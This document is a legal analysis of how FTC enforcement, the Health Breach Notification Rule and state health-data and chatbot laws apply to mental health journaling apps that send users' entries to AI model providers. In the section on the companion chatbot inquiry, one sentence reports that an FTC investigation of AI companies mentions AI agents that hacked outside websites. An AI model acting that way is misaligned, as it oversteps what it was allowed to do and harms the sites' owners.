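On 29 July 2026, the FTC sued Hims & Hers Health, a San Francisco company that sells prescription drugs, including for anxiety and depression, through online subscriptions. Utah joined the suit, as did California through Los Angeles County's lawyers. Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin joined on 10 November. Hims calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). In a statement, it accused the FTC of ignoring "substantial evidence" from an investigation that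 lasted nearly three years (Quartz, 2026). The FTC lists the case as pending, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

The FTC's privacy claims against Hims begin with what the company told its customers. According to the FTC (2026), Hims's home page said until at least late August 2023 that customers' records and sensitive information were "only accessed by the medical providers managing your care". Its advertisements offered a "100% online, private, and secure process", and some of its paid influencers called the service discreet.

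The FTC alleges that Hims sent customers' health information to Meta in two ways, one of which was uploading lists of email addresses. Between September 2020 and June 2023, Hims uploaded about 14 million addresses, and Meta matched roughly 10 million of them to its own users. Hims named the resulting advertising audiences after the treatments people had sought, sometimes in code. "Apollo" meant mental health and "Zeus" meant erectile dysfunction, but internal Meta messages gave the medical meaning in brackets after each name.

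The second way was automatic tracking. About 8 million times, Hims reported to Meta that a customer had created an account for a particular treatment or submitted a medical form. Each report could combine an email address with the type of treatment. Some of this data went through the Meta Pixel in the customer's browser, but Hims also used Meta's Conversions API, which can send the same data directly from a company's server. A researcher watching a phone or browser wouldn't see that transfer, but the FTC could demand documents, and it quotes internal messages from both companies.

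The complaint also alleges that Snap received five lists with more than a million email addresses in total, some labelled as mental health sign-ups. It names 13 other companies whose pixels Hims placed on its site.

Hims has a serious argument that it disclosed its data sharing. Its May 2023 privacy policy, quoted by Zweifel-Keegan, said the company might give advertising partners "health data or information about your sex life", and gave the example of someone reading about erectile dysfunction treatments. The FTC responds that Hims needed to disclose this clearly to the people it was promising privacy. Morgan Lewis expects a dispute over what the promises meant, and suggests that a broad word like "private" may raise different issues from a specific statement about who can see a record. A ruling on that point would matter to AI apps, many of which describe themselves as private and mention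 outside models only in their policies.

The FTC's three Section 5 counts allege deception but not unfairness, which the agency did allege against GoodRx and BetterHelp. *Hims & Hers faces seven states* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended complaint also includes an unfairness count about health data, which Florida brings under its own law. The new states raised the total from nine counts to sixteen.

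The most novel count is under ROSCA, which requires companies selling automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose all "material terms" before taking customers' payment details. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the FTC alleges that the terms Hims failed to disclose included its sharing of health information with advertising platforms. Alston & Bird's *FTC and States Sue Hims & Hers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to expand what counts as a material term.

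If a court agrees, the FTC could seek penalties and refunds for a privacy failure that would go unpunished under Section 5 alone. This count is relevant to Version A's operator because Version A is a subscription. The FTC would still have to show that subscribers care about a model provider receiving their entries the way they would care about Meta receiving them. Many users of a mental health journal probably would, but the FTC hasn't made that claim against anyone.

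### Is a model provider a "third party"?

These health cases concern companies that advertise, measure advertising or analyse how people use an app. None involves a company paid to write an app's replies. The nearest comparison is Twilio, which sends messages for other businesses through an API. The FTC named Twilio in its complaint as a recipient of user information from GoodRx, even though Twilio was a supplier. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had let recipients use the information for their own internal purposes, such as research and development.

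The settlement orders show more exactly where the FTC draws the line. BetterHelp's order generally requires a user's express consent before the company discloses her information to a "third party". The definition leaves out a service provider that meets three conditions:

- it handles the information only for BetterHelp and at BetterHelp's direction
- it discloses the information only to BetterHelp and to subcontractors under terms at least as strict
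- it uses the information only to perform the services in its contract

The orders against Flo and GoodRx use much the same wording. They bind only the companies that agreed to them, but other operators can use them as a guide to what the FTC would accept.

In generating a reply to a journal entry under a standard API contract such as OpenAI's, a model provider fits this exception and is a service provider, not a third party. This is because the contract requires the provider to follow the operator's instructions, bars training on the data unless the operator opts in, and holds subcontractors to comparable duties.

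It is harder to tell whether the orders' exceptions cover abuse-monitoring logs. When OpenAI keeps an entry to enforce its usage policies, it does so partly for its own purposes, and the third condition allows use only for the contracted services. The orders contain another exception, for a company that uses information only as reasonably necessary to obey the law, to detect fraud or security problems, or to enforce terms of use. But that exception refers to the app's terms of use, not OpenAI's usage policies.

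An operator can reasonably reply that monitoring is part of the service described in the contract. It can also copy the provider's usage policies into its own terms, so that the provider enforces both at once. These responses are probably enough for a 30-day log that few people ever open. They would be less convincing if a provider kept flagged entries for two years and studied them to improve its safety classifiers. The question resembles the European one about who controls the logs, but the answer matters less here because Section 5 has no general ban on processing health data.

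The contract matters most when an operator changes the default. If version A's operator lets OpenAI train on users' entries, OpenAI is using those entries to build its own products, so the service-provider exception no longer applies.

The FTC has brought one case in which an AI company received the user data. In March 2026, it accused the dating service OkCupid of giving Clarifai, which makes image recognition software, access to nearly three million users' photos, along with their locations and demographic details. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Clarifai's chief executive asked for the photos in 2014, and OkCupid's founders, who had invested in Clarifai, agreed. The companies signed no contract and set no limits on use, and Clarifai provided no services in return.

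OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share data with service providers and business partners, but the FTC alleged that Clarifai was neither. A model provider that bills the app under a contract restricting training is much closer to being a service provider. OkCupid and its affiliate settled, and Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier orders, this one doesn't require a continuing privacy programme or notices to users.

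### When a model API call would still be deceptive

Whether sending user text to a contracted model provider violates Section 5 depends mainly on what the operator has told its users. A promise that "your entries never leave our servers" becomes false the first time the app sends an entry to OpenAI. A claim of end-to-end encryption is also false if the provider has to read the text to answer it. Zero data retention doesn't make either statement true, because the provider still receives the text.

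Training is the next risk. Suppose version A's policy states that nobody trains AI on users' entries, and a developer later turns on data sharing with the model provider, perhaps for a discount. That change makes the statement false, even if the person who wrote it didn't know. The remedy can include deleting the model. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

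Changing a privacy policy can also expose an operator to FTC enforcement. For example, version A might launch with a small model on the operator's own servers and a promise to keep entries there, then move to Claude a year later and edit the policy. The new wording would be accurate, but the prompts would include a profile built from entries that users wrote under the old promise. In 2023, the FTC made a similar allegation against Vitagene, a genetic testing company that had widened its data-sharing policy and applied the change to people who had already sent in their information. Version A's operator should get users' agreement before sending any old entry to the new provider.

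In early 2024, FTC staff applied these principles to AI in two public posts. One warned companies that sell access to models to keep their promises about customers' data, including promises not to secretly use it for training. The other warned against quietly and retroactively changing terms to loosen data practices. The posts never had legal force, and President Trump has since replaced the FTC leadership they date from, so an operator shouldn't treat them as current policy. The duties they described still apply, because those duties come from Section 5 and older cases. Christopher Mufarrige, the current head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, made the same basic point about OkCupid: "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection*, 2026).

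If the operator makes no promises about sharing but doesn't mention the provider, the FTC could allege a deceptive omission, since who receives a diary entry seems likely to matter to the person writing it. Unfairness would be a weaker claim than it was against BetterHelp, because advertising gave BetterHelp's users little in exchange for the exposure, whereas the diary writer receives the reply she is paying for. That benefit would help the operator justify sharing the entry, but the operator would have more trouble explaining why it couldn't name the provider.

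### The companion chatbot inquiry

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about AI companions. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, but the FTC also asked how the companies use or share personal information from users' conversations.

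The study has produced little in public so far. Its report was still "forthcoming" in June 2026, when Ferguson told MLex (2026) that it would inform the FTC's enforcement strategy and signalled a cautious approach. DLA Piper (2025) had warned that such studies often take years to be published. Even a thorough report may reveal little about version A, because the orders went to large companies, not small operators that rent models.

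The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) says the investigation concerns dangers to consumers and mentions AI agents that hacked outside websites. No public information connects the investigation to how these companies handle API prompts.

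### Who must follow the Health Breach Notification Rule

The Health Breach Notification Rule (HBNR), 16 CFR Part 318, requires certain health companies outside HIPAA to report breaches. Congress ordered the FTC to write the rule in 2009, and the FTC expanded it in 2024. It doesn't apply to a company to the extent that the company acts as a HIPAA business associate. Version B's operator therefore follows HIPAA's breach rules for version B's patients, even if it must follow the HBNR for version A.

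The main duties fall on a "vendor of personal health records". An app developer is such a vendor if it offers an electronic record of identifiable health information that has the "technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources" and that exists mainly for the individual's own use. When the FTC proposed this wording in 2023, it gave the example of a depression app that accepts entries about a user's mood and can also connect to a wearable sleep monitor. Because the capacity is enough, the app is covered even for users who never connect a monitor.

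Version A looks much like that example. The woman's typed entries are one source, and a linked sleep tracker would be another. The second source doesn't have to provide health information, so location data from her phone might be enough. A journal with no connection to anything else would have a better argument that it falls outside the rule.

The information must also come from or reach a healthcare provider. In 2024, the FTC defined "health care services or supplies" to include online services for tracking matters such as medications, sleep and mental health. An app developer can therefore count as the healthcare provider, so that a user's entry becomes health information when the developer receives it. The FTC said it meant only apps with more than a tangential relation to health. That limit might exclude a general diary, but it wouldn't exclude a journal whose standing instructions are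 about relapse and self-harm.

Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, dissented from the 2024 rule, joined by Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, Joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson* (2024), she called the definition circular and argued that Congress meant doctors, hospitals and similar providers. She also argued that "technical capacity" makes the requirement of multiple sources meaningless, since nearly every app can draw some information from another source. She suggested that a gas station's loyalty app might be covered if the station sold enough medicine.

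Holyoak's reading of the statute is plausible, and a company facing a penalty would surely raise it in court. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. But Holyoak agreed that the original rule covered GoodRx, because GoodRx collected prescription information from pharmacies and other sources. If the woman has her clinic send her medication list to version A, the app would be more like GoodRx, and even the narrow reading might cover it.

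### Is an unauthorised prompt a breach?

The HBNR defines a breach of security as the acquisition of unsecured, identifiable health information without the individual's authorisation. Since 2024, the rule has explicitly included unauthorised disclosures by the company itself. The FTC had already applied that interpretation in its first two HBNR cases, against GoodRx and Premom. BenefitsPRO's *New FTC rule requires digital health apps to notify users* (2024) reports that Premom was accused of sending health data to AppsFlyer and Google and failing to tell its users.

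Whether a model API call is a breach depends mostly on what "authorisation" means, and the HBNR doesn't define it. When the FTC explained the 2009 rule, it accepted that a company may use information to improve a person's experience of the record if the use fits the company's disclosures and the person's reasonable expectations. Other sharing needed "meaningful choice", which a disclosure buried in a long privacy policy doesn't provide. The table applies those tests to version A, assuming that the HBNR covers it and the provider has a normal API contract.

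| What the operator told her | Deceptive under Section 5? | Breach under the HBNR? |
|---|---|---|
| A sign-up screen named OpenAI, and she agreed | No | No |
| The policy mentions "AI service providers", and the app presents its replies as AI | Probably not, unless other statements contradict it | Probably not |
| Nothing about outside companies | Possibly, as an omission | Arguable |
| "Your entries never leave our servers" | Yes | Very likely |

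In the third case, the dispute would again be about whether users of an AI journal expect another company's model to read their entries. The operator has the stronger argument if the provider uses the entry only to generate a reply and stores nothing, but the weaker one if the entry goes into a log that the provider's staff may read.

The operator might also argue that the entry was "secured" because it was encrypted in transit to the provider. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* gives this some support, as a passage in it treats information as secured if a vendor sends it to a service provider encrypted to federal standards, and the provider also stores it encrypted and keeps the keys elsewhere. But a model provider has to decrypt the entry to answer it, and its reviewers may open the logs. It would be odd if an operator could avoid reporting an unauthorised disclosure by encrypting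 it in transit to a recipient that can decrypt it.

A vendor must notify each affected person without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. It discovers a breach when it knows or reasonably should know of it. If sending users' entries to OpenAI is a breach, a vendor that sends them on purpose knows of the breach from the first day. A vendor that launched on 1 March would have had to notify its first users by 30 April, and would be months late if it realised its mistake in December.

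The notice must describe the information involved and normally identify the company that acquired it, so the woman would learn the provider's name. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the operator must notify the FTC at the same time as those people. For smaller breaches, it can report to the FTC once a year, within 60 days of the year's end, according to the New York State Dental Association's *FTC Issues Updated Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). If the breach affects 500 or more residents of one state, the operator must also notify prominent media outlets there.

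Violations carry civil penalties of up to $53,088 each, at the rate set in 2025. Actual penalties have been far lower. GoodRx paid $1.5 million, which is less than three cents for each of the more than 55 million people who, according to the FTC, had used or visited its service since 2017.

The model provider also has duties under the HBNR, which treats a company that handles unsecured health information while providing a service to the vendor as a "third party service provider". If thieves copied OpenAI's logs, OpenAI would have to notify version A's operator within 60 days and get an acknowledgement, and the operator would then notify its users. As under HIPAA, the two notice periods can run one after the other unless the provider counts as the operator's agent.

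The HBNR requires a vendor to tell its service providers that it is covered, whether or not a breach has occurred, so that they know the rule applies. Holyoak objected that companies unsure of their status could be in permanent violation. For version A, meeting this duty takes little effort, but it is easy to forget.

### What the FTC withdrew in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, the FTC rescinded a 2021 policy statement about health apps and the Health Breach Notification Rule (HBNR). Health apps still have a duty to notify customers, and an FTC spokesperson told CyberScoop that the 2024 rule still covers them. CyberScoop's headline, *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*, could suggest that the duty had ended, and the outlet updated its story two days later to make the effect clearer.

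In the 2021 statement, approved by a vote of three to two, the FTC said that the original rule already applied to health apps. It also said that sharing information without a person's authorisation triggers the duty to notify, as MediaPost's *Health Apps Must Notify Consumers About Unauthorized Disclosures, FTC Says* reported at the time. The statement was non-binding guidance on how the FTC read its rule. In 2024, the FTC wrote both positions into the rule itself, making them binding on companies.

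The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* says one reason for the rescission is that rulemaking had "superseded" the statement. It also cites President Trump's deregulatory agenda and calls the privacy of health information "a top priority", with the Hims case as its example. To remove the duty, the FTC would have to amend or repeal the rule through a new rulemaking, unless Congress or a court did so first.

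An operator that stopped preparing breach notices because of the headlines would be making a mistake, since a later commission could still enforce the Health Breach Notification Rule (HBNR). The FTC might not punish this soon, because its chairman voted against the 2024 rule, and the Hims complaint alleges unauthorised sharing but includes no HBNR count.

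## State health data and chatbot laws

Version A's operator also has duties under state law, which don't depend on the FTC's priorities. Washington and Nevada regulate health data held by businesses outside HIPAA, California treats some mental health apps as healthcare providers, and Utah regulates chatbots that resemble therapists. An operator with customers in all four states usually has one contract with its model provider, and that contract may satisfy one state's law but not another's.

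### Consumer health data in Washington

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) applies to companies of any size that do business in the state or aim products at people there. It covers "consumer health data", which is personal information that identifies someone's "past, present, or future physical or mental health status". This includes the use of prescribed medication and health information that a company infers from other data. The woman's relapse, her use of venlafaxine and much of the stored profile therefore count. Removing her name wouldn't necessarily take the data outside the Act, because data tied to a persistent identifier, such as the safety identifier OpenAI recommends, are still personal information.

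The operator may collect this data only with the user's consent or "to the extent necessary to provide a product or service" the user has requested. It may share the data on the same two grounds, but consent to share must be separate from consent to collect. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent to either.

Sending an entry to a model provider isn't "sharing" if the provider is a processor, a term that means much the same here as in the GDPR. The transfer must also be "consistent with the purpose for which the consumer health data was collected", and the operator must have disclosed that purpose. An operator that told the user it collects entries to generate replies can use this exception, but one that said only that it stores them probably can't.

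The two companies also need a binding contract that sets out the processing instructions and limits what the provider may do. OpenAI's standard addendum appears to meet this requirement. A provider that goes beyond its contract takes on all the duties of a regulated company for that data.

Washington's Act deals with abuse-monitoring logs more clearly than European law does. It doesn't restrict the use of data to detect or respond to security incidents, fraud, harassment, illegal acts or "malicious or deceptive activities", but the company must prove that its use qualifies. Looking for a stolen API key should qualify. A provider would have more trouble defending two years' storage of a diary entry about stockpiled tablets, since writing about suicide is neither malicious nor illegal.

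The necessity ground covers only a service requested by "the consumer to whom such consumer health data relates". An entry about Ben's psychiatrist therefore raises the same problem as under the GDPR. Ben did not request the service, so on a strict reading the operator needs his consent.

A user can ask for a list of the third parties that have received her data, but the operator can leave OpenAI off the list because a processor isn't a third party. But if she asks for her data to be deleted, the operator must pass the request to its processors, and they must delete their copies too, although backups can take up to six months. OpenAI would have to delete a saved thread, and the operator would have to delete the entries in its own database.

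The Act may also protect people who live elsewhere. It defines a consumer as a Washington resident or anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington, and "collect" includes processing data "in any manner". A woman in Ohio could argue that the Act covers her if a server in Washington processed her entry.

A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets both individuals and the attorney general sue. An individual has to show that the violation injured her business or property. Distress alone isn't enough, so a user upset that an app sent her journal to a model provider might have to argue that she paid for a subscription she wouldn't otherwise have bought.

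### Where Nevada differs

The Nevada Legislature (2023) passed a similar law, SB 370, but its definition of "share" has no exception for processors. Sending a user's entry to OpenAI therefore seems to count as sharing even under a good contract, so the operator must either get separate consent or show that the sharing is necessary. The operator could argue that a model has to read the entry to answer it. That argument is weaker for a copy kept in a 30-day log, so a separate consent screen is safer.

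Nevada also exempts "any person or entity" subject to HIPAA, whereas Washington exempts HIPAA-protected information. An operator that sells version B to a clinic is a business associate, so it could claim that Nevada's law doesn't apply to version A either. OpenAI and Anthropic could make the same claim because they sign business associate agreements (BAAs) with other customers. The wording supports this reading, though it would be odd if an operator could escape its duties to every consumer in Nevada by signing up one clinic.

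Users can't sue under the Nevada law. According to Recording Law, a legal information site, only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

### Utah's ban on sharing user input

Utah comes closest to regulating the model API call. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which HB 452 added to the state's code in May 2025, applies to suppliers of a "mental health chatbot". A chatbot fits the definition if it uses generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have with a licensed therapist, and either its supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help users manage or treat mental health conditions, or a reasonable person would believe that it can.

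A journaling app that answers each entry with a few sentences and a question might fall outside that definition if its operator sells it as a tool for self-reflection, but it probably falls within it if the operator advertises help with depression or sobriety. Apps that offer only scripted exercises, such as guided meditations, are exempt.

The supplier "may not sell to or share with any third party" either a Utah user's individually identifiable health information or user input, defined as "content provided to a mental health chatbot by a Utah user". The chapter doesn't define "share" or "third party", so it has no equivalent of Washington's exception for processors.

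The chatbot law has an exception for contractors. A supplier may share health information "necessary to ensure the effective functionality of the mental health chatbot" with a company that has a contract related to that functionality. A model provider fits this description well, since the chatbot can't answer without a model. An advertising company doesn't fit, and a crash-reporting service would have to explain why it needs the text of users' entries.

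But the exception mentions only health information, not user input. *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), from the privacy think tank FPF, describes the exceptions the same way. Suppose the woman writes two sentences, "I relapsed on Saturday" and "Ben's train was late". Read literally, the law lets the operator send OpenAI the first because it is health information, but not the second, because it is only user input. The operator couldn't send the second even if she agreed, because the ban on sharing user input has no exception for consent.

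The legislature can't have meant to protect a user's remark about a late train more strictly than a disclosure of a relapse. A court would probably avoid that result by reading "health information" broadly. The definition allows this because it covers anything that "relates to the physical or mental health or condition of an individual", as most of what someone tells a mental health chatbot arguably does. A court could also decide that a contractor isn't a third party, but the exception for contractors would then have little purpose.

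The Utah law's definition of "individually identifiable health information" doesn't require that the information identify anyone. Redacting names from an entry therefore wouldn't clearly take it outside the law, though it might take it outside HIPAA.

### What Utah requires of the contract

When the supplier uses the exception, it and its contractor must follow the applicable parts of HIPAA "as if the supplier were a covered entity" and the contractor were its business associate. Version A's operator and OpenAI would then owe HIPAA-style duties under state law, although HIPAA doesn't apply to them.

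The statute incorporates Part 160 and Subparts A and E of Part 164. Subpart E is HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which requires a business associate agreement (BAA) and lists its terms. WSGR Data Advisor (2025), a law firm's blog, also interprets the exception as calling for a BAA. The table compares the main BAA terms with OpenAI's ordinary API contract.

| What HIPAA requires of the agreement | OpenAI's ordinary API terms |
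|---|---|
| State the permitted uses and rule out others | OpenAI processes the data on the operator's behalf and instructions |
| Report improper uses and breaches | OpenAI reports breaches "without undue delay" |
| Hold subcontractors to the same restrictions | Subcontractors take on "comparable" duties |
| Support the person's rights to see and correct records and to learn of certain disclosures | OpenAI tells the operator about requests and may redirect users to it |
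| Return or destroy the data at the end, if feasible | OpenAI does so at the operator's instruction, unless the law requires it to keep them |
| Open relevant records to HHS | Perhaps not "applicable", since HHS doesn't oversee version A |

The provider's ordinary terms come fairly close to meeting Utah's requirement, but relying on them would be risky. Signing the provider's standard business associate agreement may not solve the problem. Anthropic's January 2024 version, for example, does not help a consumer app that falls outside HIPAA. The operator needs a clause requiring the provider to treat Utah users' entries as if they were protected health information, and a small company may struggle to get one.

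The Privacy Rule also brings in the minimum-necessary standard, so the operator would have to justify the old entries it attaches to each prompt.

The statute refers to "security provisions" but leaves out Subparts C and D, which are HIPAA's Security Rule and Breach Notification Rule. Some of their requirements still apply through the contract, because a BAA must require the vendor to follow the Security Rule where applicable and to report breaches to its customer. But this chapter doesn't require the operator to tell the woman about a breach, so she would have to depend on other breach laws, such as the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule.

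Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the chapter and can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also order a company to give up money it made from a violation and pay it to injured consumers. The chapter gives users no right to sue. It also doesn't settle whether each prompt is a separate violation. If it is, a company whose app has 200 Utah users who each send one prompt a night for 30 nights would commit 6,000 violations and could theoretically be fined up to $15 million.

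The model provider must also comply, because the duty falls on "the supplier and the other entity". OpenAI may not know that a customer runs a mental health chatbot with users in Utah, so the operator should tell it.

### California's medical privacy law

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act restricts what healthcare providers may disclose without a patient's authorisation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2089* (2022) extended the Act to mental health apps. A business that offers a "mental health digital service" so that people can manage their information or a medical condition now counts as a healthcare provider under the Act.

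According to Workplace Privacy Report (2022), a law firm's blog, an app meets the definition only if it collects information about a consumer's mental health or substance use disorder, is marketed as facilitating mental health services, and uses the information to facilitate those services. The marketing may therefore determine whether the law applies. An app sold as "support for your recovery" fits the definition much better than one sold as a diary, even if both run the same software.

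If the Act applies, the operator needs the woman's authorisation to disclose her entry unless an exception applies. One exception allows disclosure to companies that provide "medical data processing" or administrative services to a healthcare provider, as long as they don't disclose the information further in breach of the Act. A model provider that writes replies on the operator's instructions can plausibly claim to do medical data processing. But the phrase is decades older than language models, so it is safer for the operator to get a signed authorisation.

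The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2089 (Bauer-Kahan)* explains that the Act holds covered apps to the same confidentiality standards and penalties as healthcare providers. If a company negligently releases a person's information, that person can sue for $1,000 without proving harm. However, in *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a state appeals court required evidence that an unauthorised person had viewed the records. That would be hard to show if only software had read the entries.

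### California's consumer privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. It excludes medical information that the Medical Information Act already governs. A journal marketed for mental health would therefore mostly fall under the medical law, and a large company's general diary would fall under the consumer law. A small company's general diary could fall under neither law, even if users record sensitive health information in it, such as a relapse.

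Under the consumer law, a model provider is a "service provider" only if its contract contains certain terms. The state regulations, reproduced in Prighter's *Contract Requirements for Service Providers and Contractors*, require the contract to name the specific business purpose of the processing and to bar the provider from using the data for any other purpose unless the law permits it. Describing the purpose "in generic terms" isn't enough. An operator should therefore check that its contract names a purpose such as generating replies to users' journal entries, because "providing the services" is probably too generic.

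If the contract doesn't meet the legal requirements, the model provider doesn't legally count as a service provider. According to the regulations in Prighter's *Service Providers and Contractors*, sending it personal information may then count as a sale, which the operator must let users opt out of. An app that can't reply without the model would have to stop replying to users who opt out.

A business that never enforces its contract with a provider or uses its audit rights may lose its defence when the provider breaks the rules (American Legal Blogger, 2026). Further regulations on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits took effect on 1 January 2026. A covered operator that processes health data has to assess the risks, much as version C's operator does under the GDPR.

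The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the law. Users can sue under it only after certain data breaches, so the woman couldn't sue merely because the contract was too vague.

### Laws on AI therapy and companions

Other recent chatbot laws regulate what an app may do or claim, and have little to say about where a user's words go:

- Illinois's 2025 law bars companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, and it protects the confidentiality of therapy records but sets no terms for an app's transfers to a model provider.
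- Nevada's 2025 law (AB 406) bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care or from offering one programmed to do so, and it doesn't regulate a consumer app's data flow.
- California's companion chatbot law (SB 243), in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind minors that they are talking to AI, but it doesn't restrict sending conversations to a model provider.

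These laws give an operator a reason to call its product a diary and avoid the word "therapy". That wording may also take the app outside California's medical privacy law and Utah's chatbot law, so users could lose privacy protection.

### New York's unsigned bill

New York's legislature has twice passed a health privacy bill that would cover the journal. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the first version in December 2025, objecting that its broad definitions created "potentially significant uncertainty" about which information it covered (Becker's, *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*).

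A revised bill passed the Senate on 3 June 2026 and the Assembly the next day, according to ComplianceHub (2026). At the start of December, NYCLU was still asking supporters to press Governor Hochul to sign it (*Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*). The legislature must send her the session's bills by the end of the year, according to NYSAFP, a family doctors' association. Hochul has signed another 2026 bill, which limits the chatbot features companies may offer to children (Lewis, 2026, *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*).

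Another veto is possible. Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that the revised bill keeps the structure that businesses objected to. A company could process health information only with the person's authorisation or when "strictly necessary" for a listed purpose, such as providing a service they requested. The revised bill widens that purpose to include developing and improving the service.

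The New York State Senate's *S. 9269* would also come closer than the other state laws to requiring operators to tell users who receives their words. An operator's notice would have to name service providers "where readily available", or else give their categories. Version A's operator knows which company it pays for its model, so it would struggle to argue that the name wasn't readily available.

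The bill's contract rules would bar a model provider from combining health information from one customer with personal information it received from another. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to find misuse that is visible only across many requests, and linking requests from different apps could break this rule. The provider would also have to delete or return the data when the service ended, unless the law required it to keep them. Anthropic's two-year storage of flagged text might not qualify for that exception.

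The Business Council's *S.9269 (Krueger) / A.10357 (Rosenthal)* (2026), a business lobby's memo, objects that New York's bill, unlike Washington's law, can treat a service provider as a regulated company in its own right. This is somewhat overstated, because Washington's law does the same to a processor that goes beyond its contract. But New York's wording is vaguer, because it makes the provider's status depend on the "context".

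If Hochul signs the bill, it will take effect six months later. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. Nixon Peabody (2026), another law firm, confirms that users would have no right to sue.

### Could federal action override these laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so an operator still has to follow state law unless Congress or a court overrides it. Utah's chapter is more exposed to a court challenge than the Washington, Nevada and California privacy laws because it specifically targets AI, while those laws cover health or personal data whatever technology a company uses.

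A Senate committee has advanced a bill that would create HIPAA-like rules for data from health apps and wearable devices, as Johnson (2026) reported in August in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*. According to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (2026), an analysis by the health data vendor Sahha, the committee's text would require HHS to write rules on how the minimum-necessary standard applies to information used to train or operate an AI model. The committee also removed a requirement for apps to tell users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data.

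The bill's effect on state law would depend on its final wording. HIPAA generally allows states to set stricter protections for patients. Washington's consent rules could stay in force if Congress took the same approach in the bill, but a single national standard could replace them.

### What attorneys general have pursued

The state enforcement cases closest to these apps have concerned advertising and marketing. In July 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by California's attorney general under the state's consumer privacy law. The attorney general alleged that Healthline had sent advertisers the titles of articles suggesting that a reader had a particular diagnosis. Healthline had also assumed, without checking, that an advertising company had agreed to the required privacy terms. An app operator could make the same mistake by assuming that its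 model provider's standard contract meets California's rules.

In August 2025, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI for possibly misleading people by marketing chatbots as mental health tools. The attorney general said the chatbots claimed confidentiality, although the terms allowed the companies to log conversations and use them for advertising. Several states have joined the FTC's case against Hims & Hers. None of these matters depends on whether an app operator sent prompts to a contracted model provider, so Utah's contractor exception and Washington's processor exception remain untested on that practice.

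### Version A, state by state

The table assumes that each law covers the journal and that the operator sends entries to the model provider only to generate replies.

| State | Consent needed | Contract needed | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | None if the reply requires the data and the provider is a processor; otherwise separate consents to collect and to share | Binding instructions and limits on the provider | Attorney general; users who can show injury to business or property |
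| Nevada | Separate consent to share, unless sending the entry is necessary for the reply | Instructions and a list of the provider's permitted actions | Attorney general |
| Utah | None for health information under the contractor exception; consent doesn't lift the ban on sharing other user input | A contract related to the chatbot's functionality, with HIPAA-style terms | Division of Consumer Protection |
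| California, medical privacy law | Authorisation, unless the data-processing exception applies | No set form for that exception, but the recipient can't disclose the data further in breach of the Act | Public authorities; users after a negligent release |
| California, consumer privacy law | None with a valid contract; a right to opt out if the transfer counts as a sale | Specific purpose and limits on other uses | Privacy agency and attorney general; users after certain breaches |
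| New York, if the governor signs | None if strictly necessary for the reply; otherwise authorisation | Detailed terms, including a ban on combining customers' data | Attorney general |

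## Wiretap suits over AI vendors

Most state health data laws leave enforcement to public authorities, and Washington's lets the woman sue only if she can show an injury to her business or property. If she lived in California, she would have less to prove under the state's wiretap law. According to Privacy World (2025), a law firm's blog, that law allows claims of at least $5,000 per violation without proof of actual loss. If version A had 2,000 users in California and each could claim for a single violation, its operator could owe $10 million.

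### From telephone taps to software

California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) in 1967 to stop telephone eavesdropping. Consumers' lawyers began using it against websites only in the last several years, according to Nelson and Paulding's *One Claim Down?* (2026). The lawyers argue that code which copies a visitor's words to another company functions as a wiretap. The early suits often concerned chat windows that an outside company ran or recorded for a retailer, and most judges were sceptical of these suits, according to Inside Class Actions (2023). Suits over advertising trackers and AI call-centre tools have since done better.

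| Law | What it forbids | Whose consent makes it lawful | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPA section 631 | Tapping a telephone line, reading a message in transit, using what was learned, or helping someone else do these things | Every party's | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is more |
| CIPA section 632 | Using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication | Every party's | The same |
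| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting the contents of a communication | One party's, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | Often $10,000 per person, if the court awards it |

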